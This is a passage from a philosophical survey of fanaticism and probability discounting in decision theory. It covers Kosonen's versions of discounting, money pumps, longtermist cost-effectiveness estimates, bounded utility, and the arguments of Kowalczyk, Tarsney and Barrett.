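| A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | $5.05 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | $5.00 |

B is the same as A except that, in one state with probability 0.01, it pays $100 instead of $10. But both chances of $100 are below the threshold. Once we leave them out and rescale the remaining probabilities, A has the better chance of $10, so it ranks higher than B.

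State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. It has the same problem with the improved ticket if we divide up states by the value of their outcomes, and it can also rank options in a cycle. For example, suppose the probability threshold is 0.02 and a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on 1 and otherwise $1.

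- A is better than B, because its 0.02 chance of $1,000 counts.
- B is better than C, because C's 0.01 chance of $1,000 doesn't count.
- C is better than A. The two differ in what they pay on 2, so 1 and 2 are now separate states, each with a probability of 0.01. We ignore both, and C pays $1 on every other number while A pays nothing.

Kosonen considers two ways to avoid the cycle. The first is to divide up the states by looking at all available options together, but then adding an option can change which of the others is better. The second is to compare each option only with doing nothing, but then we can again prefer A to B in the table.

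She finds two other versions more plausible. Tail discounting orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and cuts off both ends, each with a total probability equal to the threshold. Stochastic discounting keeps the probability of an extreme gain but reduces its size to the largest gain that you have a non-negligible chance of equalling or exceeding. It treats losses the same way. Both versions use ordinary expected value to break ties and rank B above A in the table.

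Tail discounting and stochastic discounting also solve the problem of the improved ticket, because the chance of saving at least a million lives is 1 in 1,000 however finely we divide the results. The first values the ticket at about 1,004 lives and the second at about 1,005, which is also its ordinary expected value.

Stochastic discounting comes in two forms. The absolutist form measures final outcomes from an objective neutral level. The baseline form measures gains and losses relative to doing nothing, which Kosonen thinks fits the motivation for discounting better. If you already think you have a non-negligible chance of going to heaven, the thousand quadrillion happy days the mugger offers are not an extreme outcome for you, so tail discounting and the absolutist form can both imply that you should pay him. Under the baseline form, you would ignore his offer because he has only a tiny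 chance of making any difference.

She does not firmly endorse any version. In one chapter of the thesis, she argues that we must discount small probabilities to avoid absurd gambles, and uses this to resist an argument in population ethics. But after comparing the versions, she concludes that all of them "have significant problems".

### Risks that add up

Suppose that ten million laboratories each plan an experiment with a small benefit and an independent 1 in 10 million chance of releasing a disease that kills everyone. If probabilities below one in a million can be ignored, each laboratory can ignore its own risk. But if they all go ahead, the chance that at least one of them releases the disease is about 63%.

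Baseline stochastic discounting does not escape this problem, because each experiment is very unlikely to make a difference. Tail discounting does better, because it depends on how the world as a whole might turn out. If the other laboratories are going ahead, extinction is too probable to be in the tail, so the extra risk from one more experiment counts. A drawback is that, for the same reason, tail discounting sometimes recommends paying the mugger.

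Tail discounting also fails in a version of Kosonen's asteroid case. An asteroid will hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are ten million defence systems, each with an independent 1 in 10 million chance of success and a small drawback to using it. If every operator tries, they will probably stop the asteroid. But if each operator expects the others to do nothing, survival is in the tail of outcomes that tail discounting ignores, so the view implies that none of them should try.

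Yoaav Isaacs's *Probabilities cannot be rationally neglected* (2016) raised a related problem about one person who makes a series of choices. Smith and Monton replied that we should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and should not discount a risk if its total probability across them is above the threshold. Kosonen considers extending this to choices made by different people, so that each operator would ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of stopping the asteroid.

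This is a sensible way to treat asteroids, but it makes what you should do depend on the choices distant people face. An operator should try if ten million others face the same choice, but do nothing if theirs is the only defence system. This violates Separability even though the systems succeed or fail independently, so it also violates the restricted principle Wilkinson defended in 2024. We also have to decide who belongs to the group. The more people we leave out, the more often separate decisions will add up to disaster.

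Discounters also have to reject the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for everyone. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires into the air over a crowd, and everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. Each person has a negligible chance of being hit when the bullet falls, so firing is better for each of them if they discount that risk, even though the shot is very likely to injure someone.

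### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of choices in which someone's own preferences lead them to pay for something they could have had for free. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that discounters are vulnerable to money pumps because they violate Independence, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it is still better after we mix both with the same chance of some third prospect.

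An example from the thesis shows how stochastic discounting does this, with a threshold of 0.02. Getting nothing is clearly better than a fair coin flip between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. Now suppose two gambles each pay $1 with probability 0.98. Otherwise, the first gives you nothing and the second gives you the coin flip. The second gamble raises your total chance of winning $1 to 0.99, and its 0.01 chance of losing $1,000,000 is below the threshold. Stochastic discounting therefore ranks the second gamble higher, however large the loss. Tail discounting has the same problem.

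Someone can exploit this by offering you two tickets:

1. Both tickets pay $1 with probability 0.98 and otherwise give you the coin flip. The first is free and lets you swap the coin flip for nothing if you get that far. The second has a small fee and does not allow the swap.
2. You know that you would make the swap, so for you the free ticket is just a 0.98 chance of $1.
3. You ignore the possible loss on the second ticket, so it looks like a 0.99 chance of $1, and you pay the fee.

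You could have had the same gamble without the fee by taking the free ticket and never swapping, so you have paid to give up the option of swapping.

One response is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. You would take the free ticket and plan not to swap. But if you did not win the $1 immediately, you would have to accept an even chance of losing $1,000,000 when you could have walked away with nothing. Kosonen thinks that no reasonable view recommends this, and we can make the loss as large and as close to certain as we like. Even without a money pump, a discounter who could commit in advance to the coin flip would do so, which makes this a serious objection even for people who do not think that money pumps show irrationality.

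She also describes a pump based on the jump at the threshold. Discounters will pay a fixed amount to raise the probability of a prize from just below the threshold to just above it, however small the increase. She finds this less worrying, because they at least get a higher chance of the prize for their money.

Fanatics who accept Stochastic Dominance are vulnerable too. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, you hold a ticket for a St Petersburg game with slightly improved prizes. Once you learn your prize, you will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh St Petersburg game, because a fanatic thinks the game is better than any of its prizes. You foresee this, so you pay $50 now to block the later offer. But you could have kept your ticket for free by refusing both offers.

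So money pumps do not clearly favour either side. The fanatic's problem requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, and it is debatable how much we can infer from such a game about finite cases. The discounter's problem arises with three possible results, so it is harder to dismiss as a puzzle about infinity.

### Which of Wilkinson's premises can discounters reject?

Discounters, who ignore probabilities below some threshold, can answer Wilkinson's continuum argument by rejecting Minimal Trade-Offs at that threshold. This means accepting a jump in how they treat probabilities there, and the same jump lets them keep Scale Independence. Kosonen suggests that they could make this jump less abrupt by making the threshold vague, or by also reducing probabilities just above it.

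The Egyptology argument is harder to answer. Kosonen accepts Wilkinson's result that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up either Separability or Stochastic Dominance. Which one depends on the version of discounting. Baseline stochastic discounting compares each option with doing nothing, so what happened in ancient Egypt doesn't affect the ranking. But it then violates Stochastic Dominance, because it must sometimes rank Safe above Risky even when uncertainty about Egypt makes Risky stochastically dominant. The absolutist version violates Separability, so even known facts about the past can affect how options are ranked. If you learn that the past was better than you thought, you may have to stop ignoring a tiny chance of a large loss.

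Tail discounting satisfies Background Independence, because adding the same value to every outcome leaves the same outcomes in the tails. But it violates the Sure Thing Principle. It also violates Negative Reflection, by the Indology argument, because it ranks Risky higher when Risky is dominant. Russell's result shows that fanatics violate Negative Reflection too, so the Indology argument gives us no reason to prefer fanaticism to tail discounting.

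### The far future

Longtermism is the view that, in our most important decisions, the possible effects of our acts on the far future matter most. Many people suspect that it depends on fanaticism. Kosonen argues that discounting tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism, and considers three reasons to think it does.

The first is that catastrophes such as human extinction are too improbable to count. She replies that their total probability is well above any reasonable threshold. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 1 in 6 over the next century.

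The second is that if we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement, the future may not be large enough to matter so much. Kosonen compares ways of giving away $10,000, which would save about 2.5 lives if spent on bednets. The table shows how long humanity would have to last for each alternative to do as much good as bednets, assuming a population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years.

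| Use of $10,000 | Estimated cut in the risk of catastrophe over the next century | How long humanity must last |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 600 million years |

One estimate, based on natural risks alone, is that humanity can expect to last at least 87,000 years. On that figure, only AI safety beats bednets. This result depends heavily on her assumptions that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 1 in 1,000 and that spending $1 billion would reduce it by a hundredth.

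The third and most serious reason is that one donor is very unlikely to make a difference. With a threshold of one in a million, discounters ignore a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, so the donor should buy bednets. Kosonen replies that the same problem arises in the asteroid case. If discounters consider what everyone can achieve together there, they should do the same here, and $1 billion would reduce the risk by about 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. If they consider only what each person can achieve, they would let the asteroid hit, which makes their view implausible as an objection to longtermism or anything else.

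Her reply still depends on which threshold is used. The donor's 1 in 10 billion chance already counts under Monton's threshold, so there is no need to consider the group. Under Buffon's, even the effect of $1 billion is too small to count, and the group would have to include enough donors to reduce the risk by at least 1 in 10,000.

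## Can a different theory of value or risk avoid fanaticism?

A critic of fanaticism can limit how much a large prize counts, instead of ignoring small probabilities. The standard theory of this kind ranks prospects by expected utility and sets an upper limit on utility, however good the outcome. Suppose that n happy lives have a utility of n/(n + 100). Ten lives then have a utility of 0.09, 100 lives have 0.5, and 10,000 lives have 0.99, but the utility never reaches 1. A gamble with probability p of some prize, and otherwise nothing, therefore has an expected utility below p. So no such gamble with a probability of a half or less can beat 100 lives for certain, and fanaticism is false on this theory.

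We could instead say that value itself has a ceiling. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) finds this implausible in ethics, because each extra happy life seems just as valuable as the last. It is even harder to believe that each extra life of suffering is less bad than the last. Bounded utility, by contrast, lets value rise without limit but gives each further life less weight when we choose under risk.

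### Two places to put the ceiling

Russell describes two ways to build a bounded theory when the world has a near part, which we can affect, and a far part, which we can't.

The first option is to give each part its own bounded utility and add the two. The far part then contributes the same expected utility whichever prospect we choose, so the theory satisfies Separability. But it violates Compensation. Suppose we apply n/(n + 100) separately to two galaxies with 900 lives each, for a total utility of 1.8. If everyone in one galaxy dies, the total stays below 1 however many lives we add to the other. The theory also ranks two galaxies with 100 happy lives each, which have a total utility of exactly 1, above a single galaxy with any number of happy lives. Its rankings would therefore depend heavily on where one galaxy ends and the next begins.

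The second way is to add up all the lives and apply the bounded function to the total. This keeps Compensation but gives up Background Independence, as we can see by adding 1,000 happy lives that exist whatever we do.

| Background lives | Utility of 100 more lives for certain | Expected utility of a half chance of 300 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.9167 | 0.9188 |

If there are no background lives, the first 100 lives provide half of the maximum possible utility, so the sure thing is much better. Between 1,000 and 1,300 lives, the utility curve is almost straight, so the gamble is better because it produces 150 lives on average instead of 100. Which option is better therefore depends on whether 1,000 people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Russell's function −1/2ⁿ avoids this reversal, but it has no lower limit once outcomes can be bad.

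Barrett mainly objects that a ceiling on value affects too many other choices. Suppose one charity would save 1,000 lives for certain, while a research project has a 0.9 chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research seems clearly better, and its chance of success is not tiny. But if there are no background lives, n/(n + 100) ranks the charity higher, with an expected value of 0.909 against just under 0.9 for the research.

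How serious the problem is depends on the shape of the function, so Barrett is not quite right to blame such results on the value that already exists, which leaves little room below the ceiling. The charity ranks higher only if 1,000 lives would cover more than nine-tenths of the remaining distance to the ceiling. With this function, they no longer cover that much once 12 people exist.

Another of his cases is harder to avoid. You almost certainly live in a world of 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that you are the only person. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big, and the other adds a single life if it is small. With Russell's function, the value of the big world is already so close to the ceiling that the second option is better. With n/(n + 100), the second option is better once the big world has more than about 10²² people. The theory was supposed to stop us chasing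 tiny probabilities of enormous gains, but here it ranks a tiny probability of adding one life above the near-certainty of adding 10⁶⁰.

### Worse for everyone

Kosonen objects that a bounded theory, combined with an additive view of value such as totalism, can favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a volcano threatens two islands, one with 100 people and one with 300, and you have a rescue boat that can try to reach only one of them. It will certainly reach the small island if you send it there, but has only a 50% chance of reaching the large one. Nobody knows who is on which island, and each of the 400 people has the same chance of being on the large one.

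Everyone has a 1/4 chance of survival if you head for the small island and a 3/8 chance if you head for the large one. If these are the only people in the world, the choice is the one in the first row of the table, and the bounded theory implies that you should head for the small island, which is worse for every one of them.

The two islands come from Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, a paper forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* that uses them to defend fanaticism about rescues. Besides transitivity, the argument uses three principles:

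- **Greater-Chance Principle:** it is better if everyone affected has a greater chance of surviving.
- **Impartiality:** saving some people is as good as saving the same number of other people.
- **Statewise Indifference:** two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world.

Suppose there are n people on the small island and m on the large one, and the chance of reaching the large one is p. If nobody knows who is where, each person's chance of survival is n/(n + m) if you head for the small island and pm/(n + m) if you head for the large one. By the Greater-Chance Principle, heading for the large island is better whenever pm is greater than n. The other principles extend this verdict to the case where you know who is where, because the numbers of survivors are the same. Heading for the large island is therefore better if m is large enough,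 however small p is.

Each person in this argument only compares a higher chance of survival with a lower one, and doesn't have to weigh the size of a benefit against its probability. So even someone who ignores small probabilities in their own life can accept the comparison. The argument doesn't assume risk neutrality either. Kowalczyk shows the principles are consistent with a view that always gives priority to avoiding the lowest levels of welfare.

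A defender of bounded utility has to reject the Greater-Chance Principle, and there is some reason to do so. Heading for the large island brings a half chance that all 400 people die, and someone might reasonably want to avoid that risk, especially if the 400 are the last people alive. The risk doesn't count under the principle because the principle is applied to each person separately.

The argument also has a problem with infinity. Imagine an endless row of people in danger, and two ways of helping them:

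| Probability | First way saves | Second way saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Person 1 | Person 2 |
| 2/9 | Persons 1 and 2 | Persons 3 and 4 |
| 4/27 | Persons 1 to 4 | Persons 5 to 8 |
| and so on | | |

Both ways always save the same number of people, so Impartiality and Statewise Indifference imply that they are equally good. But the first way gives everyone a greater chance of survival, so the Greater-Chance Principle implies that it is better. Person 2, for instance, has a 2/3 chance instead of 1/3. Kowalczyk needs to restrict one of the principles, and then has to explain why it should hold only in finite cases, which is the question Russell asked about Simple Separability.

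### Risk attitudes that depend on the stakes

In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) resist Wilkinson's case by appealing to attitudes to risk that vary with the stakes. Bounded utility gives a simple model of such attitudes. Suppose that saving n lives has utility n/(n + 100) and that there is no background value. Then a half chance of saving three lives (0.0146) is better than saving one for certain (0.0099), but saving 100 lives for certain (0.5) is better than a half chance of saving 300 (0.375). It doesn't seem irrational to choose the gamble in the first case and the certain option in the second.

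This pattern violates Scale Independence, so anyone who finds it reasonable can reject that premise directly.

But Wilkinson's Egyptology argument doesn't use Scale Independence, and it raises the question of how to measure the stakes. If the stakes depend on the total value in the world, then what happened in Egypt, or our uncertainty about it, can change how much risk we should take. If they depend only on the difference our choice makes, Egypt doesn't matter, but the theory violates Stochastic Dominance, as baseline stochastic discounting does. Varying our attitude to risk still leaves us with one of these two problems.

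### Neither required nor forbidden

Someone can reject fanaticism without thinking that the safe prospect is better. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) treats fanaticism as the view that rationality requires us to prefer a long shot to any sure good if the prize is large enough. Anti-fanaticism is the view that rationality requires us, at least sometimes, to prefer the sure good however large the prize. Tarsney defends permissivism, the view that rationality requires neither preference.

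His argument against anti-fanaticism starts from the fact that real choices are rarely between a sure thing and a long shot. A voter's candidate already has some chance of winning, and one more vote raises it slightly. Likewise, humanity already has some chance of avoiding extinction, and a donation to reduce the risk raises that chance slightly. Anyone who finds fanaticism absurd will probably also find it absurd to give up a substantial sure benefit for a tiny change in such a probability. So a thorough anti-fanatic should hold that some sure improvement is better than any small enough shift in probability, whatever the initial probabilities.

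This leads to a cycle. For simplicity, suppose the sure improvement is one extra life and the "small" shift is 1/4. The table shows the number of happy lives in four equally likely states.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The baseline has no lives in State 1 and five in each of the other states. B adds one life in every state, while A only raises the chance of five lives by 1/4. The anti-fanatic must therefore prefer B to A. The same reasoning makes C better than B, D better than C, and E better than D. But A is certain to contain one more life than E. With a threshold of one in a million, the cycle has a million steps but still ends in a sure loss.

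To avoid circular preferences, an anti-fanatic would have to say that some outcomes can't get any better, or that a better outcome for certain is not always preferable to a worse one. Tarsney thinks these claims are even less plausible than circular preferences.

Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid the circle because they are not anti-fanatical in this wider sense. If the risk of extinction is 50%, tail discounting gives a tiny reduction in that risk as much weight as expected value theory does. A bounded theory can also give such a reduction great weight if a very good future is already likely. Saving a life would then probably improve a world already close to the upper bound on value, so it would count for little.

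Tarsney's solution is to allow incomplete preferences, so you may have no preference between A and B without regarding them as equally good. You can then trade A for B, B for C and C for D, as an anti-fanatic would. But each trade commits you to treating what you took as at least as good as what you gave up. Once you hold D, you must therefore treat it as at least as good as A. Since A is better than E, you refuse to trade D for E.

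The drawback is that many prospects are no longer comparable. A donor choosing between bednets and positronium research gets no guidance, because either choice may be permissible. What you may do also depends on your past. Someone who received D as a gift may trade it for E, but you may not, even though you face the same two prospects.

Permissivism also does not answer the Egyptology argument, and Tarsney does not try to answer it. A permissivist who accepts Stochastic Dominance must prefer Risky when uncertainty about Egypt makes Risky dominant, but may refuse it when that uncertainty is left out. This violates the separability principle that Wilkinson defended in 2024.

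### Can we trust the intuition against fanaticism?

Wilkinson distrusts our intuitions about fanaticism because people misjudge small probabilities. Barrett accepts this as a warning about first impressions, but says his opposition grows stronger on reflection. One reason is that fanaticism implies that some St Petersburg games are better than any prize they could yield. Another is that, if any chance of infinite value outweighs every finite good, we should spend our lives looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. We can't assume these probabilities always cancel out exactly.

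Neither reason depends on imagining a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so evidence that jurors confuse 1 in 100 with 1 in 1,000,000 does not undermine them. That evidence counts more against the direct intuition that a particular long shot is not worth taking.

Kowalczyk explains that intuition more charitably. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. Even a good estimate has a margin of error. If the true probability could be anywhere from 1 to 9 in 400 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is between 0.25 and 2.25. You should then be unsure whether donating is better than saving one life for certain, even if fanaticism is true.

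This explains only some of our reluctance. If the prize were ten times larger, even the lowest estimate would favour the donation, but most people would still hesitate. We can also remove the margin of error by letting a long series of fair coin flips decide the result.

Barrett defends the rejection of fanaticism in general, but is most attracted to difference-making discounting. Like baseline stochastic discounting, this theory evaluates a choice only by the difference it makes, but it applies tail discounting to that difference.

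He also treats the threshold as vague. None of the devil's trades clearly turns a probability that matters into one that doesn't, just as removing one grain of sand never clearly stops a heap from being a heap. On this view, the continuum argument fails for the same reason as the argument that a single grain must be a heap.

Difference-making discounting violates Stochastic Dominance, and Barrett uses a variant of Russell's bonus-coin case to make this easier to accept. A pointer lands left or right with equal probability. Leftie gives 2 lives if it lands left, and 4, 8, 16 and so on, with halving probabilities, if it lands right. Rightie does the reverse, so the two seem equally good. But suppose one copy of Leftie will happen whatever you do:

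| What you add | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/4 | Probability 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Leftie | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Rightie | 6 | 10 | 18 |

Stochastic Dominance now implies that adding Rightie is better. Barrett suggests applying dominance to the differences we make instead of to total outcomes, so that the two additions remain equally good. But this example needs infinitely many prizes, and his theory also violates Stochastic Dominance in finite cases, such as the one with the distant planet. Strange results about infinite games are weak grounds for giving up the principle in finite cases.

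The theory is also vulnerable to a money pump, because your baseline, what you would get anyway, changes as you trade. Suppose you ignore probabilities of 0.05 or less, and you are sure to receive $1,000,000. Someone offers you an extra $50 in return for a 0.05 reduction in your chance of the million. You ignore the reduction and accept, even if you have to pay a small fee. The resulting prospect becomes your baseline, so you accept the same offer again. After twenty trades you have swapped a certain $1,000,000 for a certain $1,000, less the fees. Barrett replies that fanatics face money pumps too.
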